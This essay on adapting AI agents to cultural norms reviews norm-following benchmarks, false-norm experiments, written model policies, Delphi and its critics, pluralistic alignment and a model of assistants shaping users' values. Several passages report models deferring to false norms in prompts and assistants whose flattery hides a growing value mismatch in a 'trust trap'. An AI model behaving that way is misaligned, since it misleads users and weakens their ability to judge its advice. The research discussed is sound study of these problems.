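The exact rule helped far more than the value did, but GPT-4 still misjudged about one story in eight, despite the advantage of having written the stories. Some errors were simple misreadings. For example, one rule advises giving an odd number of flowers but never 13, yet GPT-3.5 judged it unacceptable for Anna to bring 11 roses. Stories about gifts were the hardest, because their norms often involve numbers, colours and presentation.

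Models did better when a character had followed the norm than when the character had broken it, which suggests a tendency to agree. They did worst on stories where the rule was irrelevant. Even when given the rule, the strongest models averaged 42% on these stories, compared with 98% for people. The agent in the invented example made a similar mistake when it applied a rule about plans to insults. But the labels are debatable. In one story, Alex shares lunch with a friend who arrives unexpectedly, and the rule concerns compliments about food. The expected answer is "neither", although many readers would say that sharing lunch is obviously fine.

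The evidence on people is also limited. Two students judged 480 stories with the rule, and the test with a value covered only 36 stories, from China, India and South Korea. Crowd workers who checked a sample of 300 stories confirmed 87% of the labels, so some of the models' apparent errors may be faults in the stories.

Rao and colleagues grouped the countries into eight cultural zones. The better models scored higher on stories from English-speaking countries than on those from African and Islamic ones, even when the prompt included the exact rule. That prompt did not name the country, so the remaining gap probably comes from the rules themselves. Models apply a rule more easily when it matches the answer they would have given without it.

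### Newer models and the same source of norms

All the models in that test are now obsolete. Cheng and colleagues later used the NormAd norms with GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2 Flash, leading models in early 2025, and all three still violated some of the norms in their replies. Violations were less common for countries such as the United States and Sweden than for China or South Korea.

*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) also uses the Cultural Atlas. Its test covers the same number of countries as the earlier one but is larger, with 9,261 scenarios. Three open models gave free-form advice, and two LLM judges decided whether it fitted the documented norm. People agreed with these judges about 86% of the time. The table shows the share of advice that fitted.

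| What the prompt contained | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen-3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the situation | 43.7% | 40.4% | 51.9% |
| Country | 58.2% | 63.2% | 74.5% |
| True norm | 76.0% | 77.4% | 82.4% |
| Country and true norm | 92.6% | 93.1% | 95.5% |
| Country and false norm | 17.6% | 16.2% | 42.9% |

When given both the country and the norm, the newer models failed in only 5 to 7% of cases. This is a large improvement on the NormAd results, but the tests differ. The newer one has no stories where the norm is irrelevant, the kind on which the older models did worst.

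When given only the country and two options to choose from, the models picked the right one 76% to 87% of the time, far more often than they gave the right advice unprompted. Multiple-choice tests would therefore have made them look better than they did in their own replies. Reading those replies is a more reliable way for a developer to check whether a new rule works.

### A new rule that contradicts the default

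Rules that oppose a model's default norm should be the hardest to teach. Arif and colleagues tested norms from outside the English-speaking countries that contradicted the advice a model gave when it had no cultural information. The models followed these norms 61% to 67% of the time when the prompt stated only the norm, and 88% to 92% of the time when it also named the country. Stating where a rule applies therefore makes a model more likely to depart from its default.

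Stating a rule in the prompt has the same effect when the rule is wrong. In Indonesia, people do not usually open a gift as soon as they receive it. When the prompt included the false rule that they do, the models mostly advised the host to open it. Llama and Gemma resisted false norms less often when the prompt named the country.

The models still had the correct norm when a false one in the prompt misled them. Arif and colleagues tested Llama on cases it had answered correctly when given only the country. With a false norm added to the prompt, Llama gave the right advice in only 25.5% of these cases. When the researchers kept the same prompt but blocked Llama from using the words of the norm as it answered, the figure rose to 88.9%. Gemma's results were similar. The models take in true and false norms at the same layers and do little to check either against what they learned in training.

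How the prompt presented the norm mattered more than any other variable tested. Qwen resisted 48% of false norms in the plain version, 5% when the norm was attributed to a guide to local customs, 86% when the norm was presented as hearsay, and 91% when the user expressed doubt. This is a problem for retrieval because a retrieved norm usually comes with a source. If the stored norm is outdated, the agent will probably repeat it with confidence.

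Training can make models more sceptical. Arif and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of correcting false norms. This raised the share of false norms the models resisted to between 85% and 92%, and the share was about as high for countries not seen in training. However, the models also followed true norms 5 to 7 percentage points less often. Fine-tuning on correct advice about each country, without such examples, made the models less sceptical. They learned more about the countries but resisted only 4% to 15% of false norms.

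Greater resistance helps an agent reject false norms, but it can also stop the agent from keeping up with real changes. If Indonesians began opening gifts as soon as they received them, a true report of the change would look exactly like the false norms in this test. Arif and colleagues warn that a model trained to resist may dismiss someone who describes a real custom of her own community. To distinguish false claims from accurate ones, the agent needs to know the rule's date and source, and the group it covers. A user who says that her own team in Bangkok criticises plans openly has not contradicted the general norm in Thailand, so the agent can accept her rule for that team without changing the norm it applies to the country as a whole.

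### Written policies

A written policy collects rules in one document and can state who may change them. Rao, Khandelwal and colleagues proposed an early version, the in-context ethical policy, in *Ethical Reasoning over Moral Alignment* (2023). They argued that developers should teach a model to reason from whatever policy the prompt contains, rather than build one set of morals into it. GPT-4 did this almost perfectly in their first tests, though the models still leaned towards Western values.

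*Controllable Safety Alignment* (2024), or CoSA, applies a similar idea to safety. It trains a model to follow a "safety config", a plain-language description of what content is acceptable, which is added to the prompt when the model is used. A company that makes violent video games could permit descriptions of bloodshed that a school would not. Because a config can make the model more permissive, the researchers want only authorised users to change it, and only after a review.

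OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is an open model that checks whether a piece of content violates a policy. Whoever runs the model writes the policy and supplies it along with the content. A developer could use the model to check an agent's draft replies against a new norm, but would need something else to rewrite the drafts that fail.

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are much broader documents about how each company's models should behave. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes an October 2026 revision that gives OpenAI, developers and users successively narrower powers. The revision also adds a default of following relevant social norms. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution likewise lets businesses that build on Claude adjust its defaults, and lets users adjust them further within the limits those businesses set.

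| Policy | Who may add a rule | What the rule may override | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context ethical policy | Whoever writes the prompt | The model's default moral judgments | The weights, including any bias in them |
| CoSA | Authorised users, after review | The model's default limits on content | The review process and the weights |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Whoever runs the classifier | Earlier versions of the policy | The behaviour of the agent whose replies it checks |
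| Model Spec | OpenAI; developers and users within its boundaries | Defaults, such as following social norms | OpenAI's firm safety boundaries |
| Anthropic's constitution | Anthropic; businesses and users within its limits | Claude's default behaviour | A short list of absolute prohibitions, such as helping to make weapons of mass destruction |

A user's rule about criticising managers is well within these limits, though that doesn't mean the companies have set the right limits.

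The first three policies in the table take effect as soon as someone edits the text, but the two company documents work mainly through training. Stanczak and colleagues describe how a developer uses a constitution to generate comparisons of better and worse replies, then fine-tunes the model on them. A new sentence in such a document may therefore change nothing until the next round of training. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report on the revision, OpenAI acknowledged that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new Spec. Developers' and users' instructions avoid this delay because they are part of the prompt.

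### Vague and conflicting rules

No policy can list every case. Stanczak and colleagues compare a policy to an incomplete contract. In their example, a rule against "harmful bias" leaves the model to work out what counts as harmful and what counts as bias.

For about a third of their scenarios, Arif and colleagues also tried giving models a general value, such as "Avoiding harm or offense to others is important." With only the value, models chose the better of two options 82% to 94% of the time, but the advice they wrote themselves fitted the norm only 61% to 75% of the time. In one scenario, a user asks how to give feedback to a colleague in Thailand who has presented a plan full of errors. The value makes avoiding offense a priority but doesn't specify that the user should point out the errors indirectly. Giving models both the country and the value raised the share of fitting advice by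 8 to 13 percentage points over giving the country alone.

The revised Model Spec relies on the model's judgment for such gaps. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to handle situations their instructions do not address. The Spec teaches this partly through examples. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they give little guidance in hard cases. A developer who adds a rule about criticism should therefore include a borderline example, such as a sarcastic objection, along with clear ones, such as a polite objection and an insult.

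The Model Spec uses a "chain of command" to decide which of two conflicting rules applies. This works best if the rules come from people with different authority. Suppose a company tells its workplace agent to advise staff to raise objections in private, and a user then explains that her team argues openly. If the instruction is a strict policy, the agent should follow it. If the company meant it only as advice for people who don't know their team's customs, the agent can use what the user said about hers. The agent can't tell from the chain of command alone which the company intended, so the company should state whether users may depart from the rule.

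Ranking rules by authority does not help when one user supplies two conflicting rules, and their order may then affect the reply. When Arif and colleagues placed a false norm before the country instead of after it, resistance rose by 21 to 33 percentage points. They did not test pairs of conflicting rules, but the result gives developers a reason to try both orders.

### Drift in a long conversation

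An agent can also follow a rule in its prompt less closely as a conversation grows. In 2024, Kenneth Li and colleagues had pairs of chatbots talk to each other and found that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 drifted noticeably from their instructions within eight rounds. They thought this happened because the models gave less weight to the original instructions as more text accumulated.

Newer evidence is more encouraging but less direct. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) gave simulated people values based on World Values Survey profiles and had them converse repeatedly. By a strict measure, values drifted in 1.9% of the people played by GPT-4o and 6.4% of those played by Gemma 4 E4B, the small model that did best in Liu and colleagues' memory tests. However, this measure compares a person's values over the whole history with those in the first two conversations, so it misses errors present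 from the start. Many simulated people with moderate profiles ended up closer to traditional and survival values than they should have been.

An agent can also keep following values of this kind more easily than a narrow rule that opposes its default. A user might mention her team's custom in her first message, discuss a spreadsheet for an hour and then describe an argument with her manager, and the agent may have returned to advising tact. A program could guard against this by storing the rule separately and adding it to the prompt again whenever the user mentions a disagreement at work. The developer in the invented example could test whether that is necessary by sending the same 60 messages after one, ten and fifty turns of unrelated conversation and comparing the counts.

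## Whose norms should the agent apply?

A policy can settle who may give an agent a rule, but not whether the rule is good. Suppose a user writes, "My husband hit me last night and I told my sister. People here say a wife keeps such things in the family. Was I wrong?" An agent that applied her community's norm would tell her she was wrong, which would be a terrible answer. But an agent that had no information about the norm would also serve her badly, because it could not warn her how her husband's relatives might react.

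Rules of thumb describe what the people around someone approve of, which a survey could also find out. They don't establish whether that person did wrong, which is a prescriptive question. A developer whose agent gives advice therefore needs a reason for treating one group's norms as the standard.

### Approval by a crowd

An agent could treat whatever most people think as correct. Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021, shows what this would involve, although its developers never recommended using it that way. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) describe training it on 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations, most of them adapted from Social Chemistry 101. Delphi judged short descriptions, labeling killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong.

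*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Delphi matched crowdworkers' judgments 92.8% of the time on examples it had not seen, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4 when it had no examples to learn from. The workers were mostly educated, white Americans, so even a perfect score would only have shown that Delphi could predict that group's judgments.

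Visitors to Delphi's website soon found verdicts that hardly anyone would endorse. Delphi rated genocide okay "if it creates jobs". Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as acceptable but spending $15 billion as wasteful. The developers added a disclaimer within days. These verdicts were mostly failures to predict the crowd's judgments, and a better model would make fewer of them.

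A more lasting criticism applies even to a model that predicts people's average judgment perfectly. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, compare Delphi with a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess came very close. Anyone could check that guess by weighing the ox, but there is no comparable way to check a moral judgment, so they call it a category error to treat the average judgment as the right one. They point out that in parts of Europe most people hold prejudices against Roma, which a model trained on local opinion could learn.

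They also reject the claim that Delphi is purely descriptive, because telling someone that an act is wrong tells them not to do it, whatever the developers intended. A revised version of the paper, *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022), adds that such systems are dangerous because they shut out debate. Societies gave up slavery, for example, because people challenged accepted views. A user cannot challenge Delphi's verdict in this way, because no particular person holds it or has to defend it. The crowdworkers judged other situations and have no control over how the model uses their answers.

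Jiang and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper. They compare Delphi to the World Values Survey, which reports moral opinions without endorsing them, and they oppose using Delphi for advice. They answer the charge that conflicting judgments cannot yield a consistent standard by arguing that moral philosophy usually starts from conflicting judgments. In John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, for example, a person compares judgments about cases with general principles and revises whichever seems less secure until the two fit together.

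The comparison with a survey works for a sentence such as "Most of your neighbours would disapprove", but not for "You were wrong", said to someone who is deciding what to do next. An agent can therefore tell the woman what her neighbours probably think, which she may need to know for her own safety, without telling her that they are right.

The appeal to reflective equilibrium answers the point about consistency, but Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi carries out only half of the method. It collects judgments but has no principles for correcting them. Jiang and colleagues also suggest that people who believe in objective moral truths could see averaging judgments as a way to approach those truths, just as averaging many people's guesses can approximate the number of marbles in a jar. But averaging does not remove errors that many people share, such as prejudices, just as it does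 not remove mistakes that language models share.

### When the majority benefits from the norm

Averaging is most dangerous for the people a norm harms, because they are often outnumbered. Kim and colleagues concede that ProsocialDialog may favour dominant opinions at the expense of marginalised groups, and that such opinions have historically served to justify oppression. In response, they published each worker's safety labels so that later researchers can see who disagreed, and included rules against racist and sexist remarks. Most workers were white, liberal-leaning Americans, so these rules also reflect the views of a particular group.

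Jiang and colleagues tested whether Delphi agreed with statements that combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the roughly 8,000 statements overall, but with 6.1% of those about socio-economic groups such as poor or homeless people. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", overall disagreement fell to 0.2%. Some of the original errors may therefore have been accurate reports of how the world treats poor people, but such reports are still a problem if an agent uses them to advise poor people.

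The researchers then decided where the crowd's judgments needed correcting, though crowd workers still supplied the new judgments. The workers checked Delphi's answers to 78,131 questions from visitors to the website, many of which concerned race, gender and other identities. Training on their corrections roughly halved the errors on the original statements, to 0.7%.

Another remedy is to keep people's ratings separate and decide openly how to combine them. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe this as scoring replies with a jury. If n jurors give a reply the scores u₁ to uₙ, one family of formulas for the overall score is:

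w = ((u₁¹⁻ᵅ + u₂¹⁻ᵅ + … + uₙ¹⁻ᵅ) / n)^(1 / (1 − α))

The number α sets how much weight the worst-off jurors get. At 0, the formula gives the ordinary average. As α grows, the result approaches the lowest score any juror gave. (At exactly 1, the formula is undefined and the geometric mean replaces it.)

Suppose the jury consists of the woman and nine neighbours. The reply "You should have kept quiet" gets 8 from each neighbour and 1 from her. The reply "You did nothing wrong" gets 5 from each neighbour and 9 from her.

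| Weighting | "You should have kept quiet" | "You did nothing wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0 (average) | 7.3 | 5.4 |
| α = 2 | 4.7 | 5.2 |
| Very large α (lowest score) | 1 | 5 |

The ratings are the same in every row, but the better reply changes. No survey can determine the right value of α, because choosing it means deciding how much one person's suffering counts against other people's approval. With a high value, a single fanatic could veto a reply that everyone else found fair. The method also assumes that a 5 from one juror means the same as a 5 from another, and it can consider the woman's rating only if someone puts her on the jury.

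### From disagreement to relativism

If majorities can be wrong and experts disagree too, it may seem more respectful to let each society be its own judge. Moral relativism turns this thought into an argument:

1. Societies disagree about which acts are right.
2. No neutral method can settle these disagreements.
3. So no society's morality is more correct than another's.
4. So an act is right for a person if her society approves of it.
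5. So outsiders, including an agent, should judge her by her society's norms.

The first premise is true, but people differ less in their values than it suggests. Some disagreements come from different beliefs about facts, as when people in Bhubaneswar thought that a widow who ate fish would offend her dead husband's spirit. Different factual beliefs don't explain other disagreements, such as the class differences that Haidt and colleagues found.

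The step from the second line to the third is weak, because there was a fact about what the stars are made of even when people had no way to settle it. In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), the philosopher J. L. Mackie offered a better reason for the third line. He thought variation in moral codes is easier to explain if people come to approve of the way of life they take part in than if they all perceive the same moral facts with varying success. For example, people seem to approve of monogamy because they live in monogamous societies, rather than the other way round.

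This is a serious argument, but the fourth line doesn't follow from it. Mackie concluded that there are no objective moral values. If he was right, the woman's community has no more authority over her than anyone else does. The fact that no morality is more correct than another would not make each one correct within its own community. The fourth line also makes every reformer wrong by definition until she has persuaded a majority, and it doesn't specify which society counts. The woman belongs to a country, a religion, a generation and two families, and her sister may have seen nothing wrong with the conversation.

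The last step concludes that everyone has a duty not to interfere with other societies, which contradicts the argument's premise that no duty binds everyone. The philosopher Bernard Williams pointed this out in *Morality* (1972).

An agent can adapt its advice on manners to different cultures without accepting relativism. Rudeness counts against an act everywhere, and in Iran it is rude to accept a driver's first refusal of payment, so a passenger in Tehran should insist on paying. The same principle leads to different advice where people attach different meanings to the same act. This reasoning covers most etiquette questions, but not the norm of silence about domestic violence, because a blow injures the woman whatever her neighbours take it to mean.

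### Two accounts of a common core

Shweder's interviews in Bhubaneswar are often cited to show how much morals vary, but he and his coauthors argued in 1987 that any moral code with a rational appeal has some mandatory features. These include the ideas that some acts are wrong whatever people prefer, that one should not cause harm, and that one should treat like cases alike. They considered other features discretionary, such as whether a code starts from rights or from duties, and who or what it protects.

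The philosopher Bernard Gert was more specific. In *Common Morality* (2004), he argued that all rational people want to avoid death, pain, disability, and the loss of freedom or pleasure unless they have a reason to accept them. Ten rules follow from this:

- Do not kill, cause pain, disable, deprive of freedom or deprive of pleasure.
- Do not deceive or cheat.
- Keep your promises, obey the law and do your duty.

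A person may break a rule only if an impartial rational person could accept everyone knowing that such breaches are allowed. A husband who hits his wife for answering back fails this test because few people would accept a public rule that lets the stronger spouse hit the weaker one. If the wife tells her sister about it, she breaks none of the ten rules unless she had promised to keep it secret. Even then, an impartial person could allow her to break the promise to get help.

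Gert claimed that moral disputes take place within a framework most people already use, though he did not claim that its rules settle everything. People can rank the same harms differently, disagree about whether the rules protect animals and fetuses, or have different expectations of what would happen if everyone knew that a breach was allowed.

Jiang and colleagues added Gert's ten rules to Delphi. The combined system splits a situation into parts, collects Delphi's verdict on each, and adds verdicts based on the rules. It then looks for the overall judgment that leaves the fewest serious contradictions. This system correctly condemned mass genocide "for greater good". Accuracy rose by 3.7% on morally charged trick questions but fell by 2.0% on ordinary ones. The rules evidently corrected some of Delphi's errors, but this test could not show whether people in other societies accept the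 rules.

### Hare's two levels

Even people who share a few basic rules need more detailed ones for daily life, and these detailed rules sometimes conflict. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), the philosopher R. M. Hare divided moral thought into two levels. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple rules they learned growing up, such as keeping promises and not gossiping about the family. At the critical level, they decide which rules to have and what to do when rules conflict. Hare, a utilitarian, thought critical thinking should give equal weight to the preferences of everyone affected.

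Hare described two imaginary characters to explain why people need both levels of moral thinking. An "archangel" knows all the facts, thinks instantly and has no selfish bias, so it can work out the best act each time without rules. A "prole" cannot think critically at all and has to take rules from others. Real people have something of both. They rarely have time to work everything out, and when they try, they tend to conclude that the best act is the one that suits them. So it is safer to follow good general rules most of the time, and to examine those rules in a calm moment or when they conflict.

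The rule that families keep their troubles private may be good at the intuitive level, since it spares people embarrassment and gives quarrels time to pass. In this case, it conflicts with a rule to protect people from injury. The woman's injuries matter far more than her husband's embarrassment, so critical thinking would allow her to speak. It might also lead to an exception to the rule, so that other women in her position don't have to ask.

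Rules of thumb closely resemble Hare's intuitive rules. When an agent holds them for millions of people, someone still has to do the critical thinking:

- The company can do it through training and published policies, but it has commercial interests and knows little about most of the communities affected.
- The user knows her own situation best, but she may be looking for an excuse, which is the danger that made Hare favour firm rules.
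- The model can do it while composing a reply. It is fast and has no embarrassing secret of its own to protect, but if it reasons badly, it may repeat the mistake in thousands of private conversations.
- The community can do it through argument, but the people whom a rule harms may be afraid to take part.

Williams scorned arrangements in which an elite reasons about consequences while everyone else follows the rules. He called this "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors. A company that revised its agent's norms without ever telling its users would fit the description. Talat and colleagues' demand that people be able to contest moral judgments applies here too.

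A developer could reduce the risk by treating exceptions to a rule differently from changes to it. The agent could depart from a rule in one conversation if following it would injure someone, and it would tell the user when it did. Changing the rule for everybody would require a public reason and a way for the people who live under it to object.

### Ways to answer a divided public

Researchers have proposed several standards for an agent whose users disagree. Sorensen and colleagues define three kinds of pluralistic model. A steerable model takes on the perspective of a chosen group or value. An Overton model presents all the reasonable answers. It is named after the Overton window, the range of opinions the public finds acceptable at a given time. A distributional model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. Other researchers propose that the agent follow terms that different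 groups could accept, or the standards of a good assistant. The table shows what an agent built on each idea would probably tell the woman.

| Standard | Likely reply |
|---|---|
| Norms of the user's community (steerable) | You should have kept it in the family. |
| All reasonable views (Overton) | Many people would say it was private. Others would say you were right to tell someone. |
| Spread of opinion (distributional) | One view or the other, in proportion to its support |
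| Terms all groups could accept | You did nothing wrong. |
| Ideals of a good assistant | You did nothing wrong. Are you safe now? |

**The user's community.** Most of the methods described so far for adapting to a culture are steerable in this sense. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) also classes personalisation, which steers a model towards an individual user's values, as steerable pluralism. Cultural adaptation and personalisation usually lead to similar responses, but they conflict here because the norm in the woman's culture is to stay silent and she has already decided to speak. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a broad label can hide differences among the people it covers. Wives in her community may think differently from husbands, and many people of both sexes may privately reject a norm that they believe everyone else supports. Sorensen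 and colleagues also acknowledge that developers have to decide which perspectives a model may adopt, and steerability itself provides no way to decide.

**All reasonable views.** Presenting several views suits a question such as whether to take a job far from one's parents, because it helps the user think instead of deciding for them. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trained a single small model to do this. An earlier system needed separate models for different communities and another to merge their answers. It is harder to decide which views are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if significant parts of the population agree with it. The advice to keep quiet would qualify just because it is popular, unless a developer excluded it. An agent that listed it beside the alternative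 would be treating the woman's safety as one opinion among several. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, but in her town that would make the reply worse by showing her that many people favor keeping quiet.

**The spread of opinion.** If 70% of her community favoured silence, a distributional agent would recommend silence to about seven of every ten women who asked. This standard is poorly suited to a helpline. It makes more sense for simulating a survey, where a model that always gave the majority's answer would leave out minority views. Ordinary training for helpfulness seems to make models worse at matching the spread of opinion. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers with survey answers using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. For Gemma 7B, a small model of the time, the distance rose from 0.36 before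 such training to 0.52 after it for American answers, and from 0.33 to 0.51 for Japanese answers.

**Terms all groups could accept.** *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) argues that the task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than to identify the true ones. One test it considers is Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose rules without knowing what position they will occupy. Someone who didn't know whether they would be the husband or the wife would be unlikely to choose a rule of silence. Of the standards that rely on other people's views, this is the only one that clearly protects the woman, because it requires terms she could accept rather than just counting her as one vote.

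Negotiation among everyone affected would take too long for a chat. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) therefore proposes that an agent use quicker approximations of the agreement people would reach through a fair process. This resembles Hare's scheme, with fair agreement replacing the greatest good as the standard behind the everyday rules. The weakness is that the agent has to imagine what each party would say. If it learned about wives mainly from text by people who approve of the norm, it might imagine a wife who consents to it.

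**The ideals of a good assistant.** *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argues that a general-purpose assistant should follow the normative ideal of an assistant, rather than satisfy one person's preferences or follow human norms at large. Preferences then serve as evidence about what good assistance is. A good adviser would not scold the woman or lecture her about her culture, and would think of her safety before her question about blame. But people's ideas of a good adviser differ. In some places, a respected elder asked for help is expected to keep the couple together. The ideal therefore needs to be one that the people affected could agree to, so this approach still requires a search for fair terms.

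### Do values have to converge?

Some hopes for a single standard rest on the idea that people would eventually agree if they had enough information and time to reason together. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt* (Leibo et al., 2025) calls this the axiom of rational convergence and explores what AI safety looks like without it. The paper compares dropping the axiom to replacing the parallel postulate in geometry, which produces a different but consistent system. Its title comes from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who described moral progress as sewing together a large, colourful quilt rather than seeing a deep truth more clearly.

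Dropping the axiom that values converge has a practical advantage, because a developer who expects convergence may treat today's differences as temporary errors and push users towards what the developer thinks is the final answer. Without that expectation, the developer will look for ways to let groups with lasting disagreements live alongside one another. The evidence gives this approach some support, since norms change through habit, sanctions and chance as well as argument.

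Leibo and colleagues picture society as a quilt in which each community is a patch with its own norms. This picture is less helpful when people in the same household disagree. If a wife wants to seek help and her community's norms forbid it, applying those norms settles the matter against her. The view therefore needs some account of what members may demand from their own group. People can agree on these demands without sharing values. A religious neighbour and a secular one might both think the wife may seek help, the first because her body belongs to God and the second because it belongs to her.

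### A floor under adaptation

One way to protect her is to set a floor, a short list of things the agent will not do regardless of local norms or the user's instructions. OpenAI's Model Spec sets firm boundaries of this kind, but they mainly concern catastrophic misuse. A floor for everyday advice might state that the agent never tells people that they deserve serious injury or must hide it.

The best argument for a floor is that each of the other standards already relies on a limit somebody has set. This argument doesn't require proof that any moral rule is objectively true. A steerable model needs a list of permitted perspectives, and an Overton model needs a boundary between reasonable and unreasonable answers. Sorensen and colleagues suggest a similar boundary to stop distributional models from repeating harmful majority views. Fair agreement depends on who takes part and on nobody being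 threatened. A developer must therefore either state the limit where users can read and criticise it or leave it hidden in the training data.

A floor can also keep norms open to change. A norm of silence stops the people it harms from describing that harm, so the lack of complaints is poor evidence that they accept the norm. An agent that repeated it to every woman who asked would make it even harder to find out what the community really thinks. The agent also risks far more harm by wrongly telling a woman to keep quiet, which could get her killed, than by wrongly supporting her, which may lead to some awkward family dinners she could have avoided.

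Critics can reply that a universal minimum standard also reflects particular people's norms. Jiang and colleagues admit that even the Universal Declaration of Human Rights may not be acceptable to everyone, and that it necessarily excludes some views, such as those of people who support slavery. In 1947, while the United Nations was drafting it, the American Anthropological Association warned that such a declaration might express only the values of Western Europe and America. Delegates from China, Lebanon and India helped to write the text, and no state voted against it in 1948, but much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule and had no vote. Today, a few companies set the limits on conversational agents for users in nearly every country.

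Making the floor more general does not solve the problem. *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment* (2023) proposes five values based on what human existence requires: survival, sustainable intergenerational existence, society, education and truth. Few people would reject them, but the woman's in-laws could cite "society" in defence of keeping families together. Some of her neighbours would dispute any rule specific enough to decide her case. It is harder still to decide whether the floor should cover the widow in Bhubaneswar, who may share her community's reasons for restricting what she eats.

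This worry has a basis in colonial history. In 1829, the British governor-general banned sati, the burning of widows on their husbands' funeral pyres, in Bengal. British officials often cited such customs to justify ruling India. But some Indians also objected to sati. The Bengali reformer Ram Mohan Roy had campaigned against it for about a decade before the British used their power to outlaw it.

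A floor is not wrong just because it began as somebody's norm, since the local norm it overrides did too. But its origin is a reason to make the people who write it justify it, above all to the people it claims to protect. It is also a reason to keep the floor low, so that it covers only harms that victims nearly everywhere try to escape: death, serious injury, confinement and being cut off from help. Such a floor would allow the rule against eating fish if the widow accepted it, but not if her relatives starved her or locked her up to enforce it.

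A low floor limits what the agent endorses, but it doesn't require the agent to condemn a community or act behind the user's back. In the case of the woman who told her sister, the agent could say that she had done nothing wrong and ask whether she was safe. It could then use what it knew about the local norm to help her work out who was likely to be angry and whom else she could trust.

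## What happens to norms when many people rely on adaptive agents?

If an agent tells millions of people that their colleagues expect tact, it may change what they believe about one another, and in Bicchieri's account those beliefs keep a norm in force. Widely used agents could slow changes in norms by returning people to their old values. They could also distort norms by agreeing too readily with users, stereotypes or governments. There is little evidence yet on whole societies, so researchers have built mathematical models to work out what might happen.

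### Users, assistants and changing conditions

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, 2026) models a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. It represents a person's values as a list of numbers, V. The assistant stores an estimate of those values, M, which it learns from the user's past. E is the set of values that would serve the user best in current conditions, so it changes as they do.

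At each step, the assistant moves its picture part of the way towards the user's present values:

M(next) = M + λ(V − M)

The number λ is the speed at which the assistant relearns. If λ is low, the assistant works from an old picture.

The user's values change for four reasons:

V(next) = V + w(E − V) + α(M − V) + u(N − V) + random exploration

Here w is how fast the user learns from her surroundings, α is how strongly the assistant pulls her towards its picture of her, and u is how strongly her neighbours pull her towards their average values. N. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", but in these equations it measures the assistant's influence on the user.

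An assistant could slow a user's adjustment to new norms without arguing for the old ones. Suppose a woman who deferred to her managers at her last job joins a firm where people argue openly. If her assistant keeps drafting deferential emails and she keeps sending them, she will take longer to adapt to the new firm's norms.

### How far behind does the user fall?

The simplest case has one user, no neighbours and no random exploration, and a single number represents each set of values. If conditions drift by v per step, V and M eventually move at the same speed as E, and the gaps between them stay constant.

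For the assistant's picture to move by v per step, λ(V − M) must equal v. M therefore trails V by v/λ.

For the user to move by v per step, what she learns must also make up for the assistant's pull, so w(E − V) − αv/λ = v. V therefore trails E by:

v(1 + α/λ) / w

Tomašev and colleagues derive the same steady-state result. The table gives the gaps when v = 0.01, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.1.

| Gap | No pull (α = 0) | Some pull (α = 0.2) |
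|---|---|---|
| User behind conditions | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Assistant's picture behind user | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Assistant's picture behind conditions | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Calculating one step confirms the last column. Learning moves the user forward by 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, and the assistant moves her back by 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. She advances by 0.01 overall, just enough to keep the gap from growing.

The extra lag depends on the ratio of the assistant's pull, α, to its relearning rate, λ, so doubling the relearning rate reduces the extra lag as much as halving the pull. Any constant pull leaves the user further behind than no pull would.

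The lag grows if the user also learns about the world through the assistant. In an extension of the model, a share of what she takes to be current conditions is the assistant's outdated estimate of them. If that share is half, her lag in the example rises from 0.3 to 0.7.

### The trust trap

In the model, the user decides how much to rely on the assistant by how well it matches her own values. The probability that she uses it is:

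exp(−γ(V − M)²)

The parameter γ, which is 5 in most of the simulations, sets how much a mismatch reduces the user's reliance on the assistant. In both columns of the worked example, the assistant's picture is 0.1 behind the user, so she relies on it about 95% of the time, even though her lag behind conditions triples between the columns. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, in which the user and the assistant agree with each other while both fall behind.

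With the model's default settings, the pull lowers her success score from 0.93 to 0.73. The model scores success from 0 to 1 by closeness to E, and it scores the tasks she delegates by how close the assistant's picture is to E.

Flattery can hide a mismatch that would otherwise put the user off. If the assistant relearned so slowly that its estimate of her lagged by 0.5, she would use it only 29% of the time. If flattery concealed 80% of the squared gap, she would use it 78% of the time.

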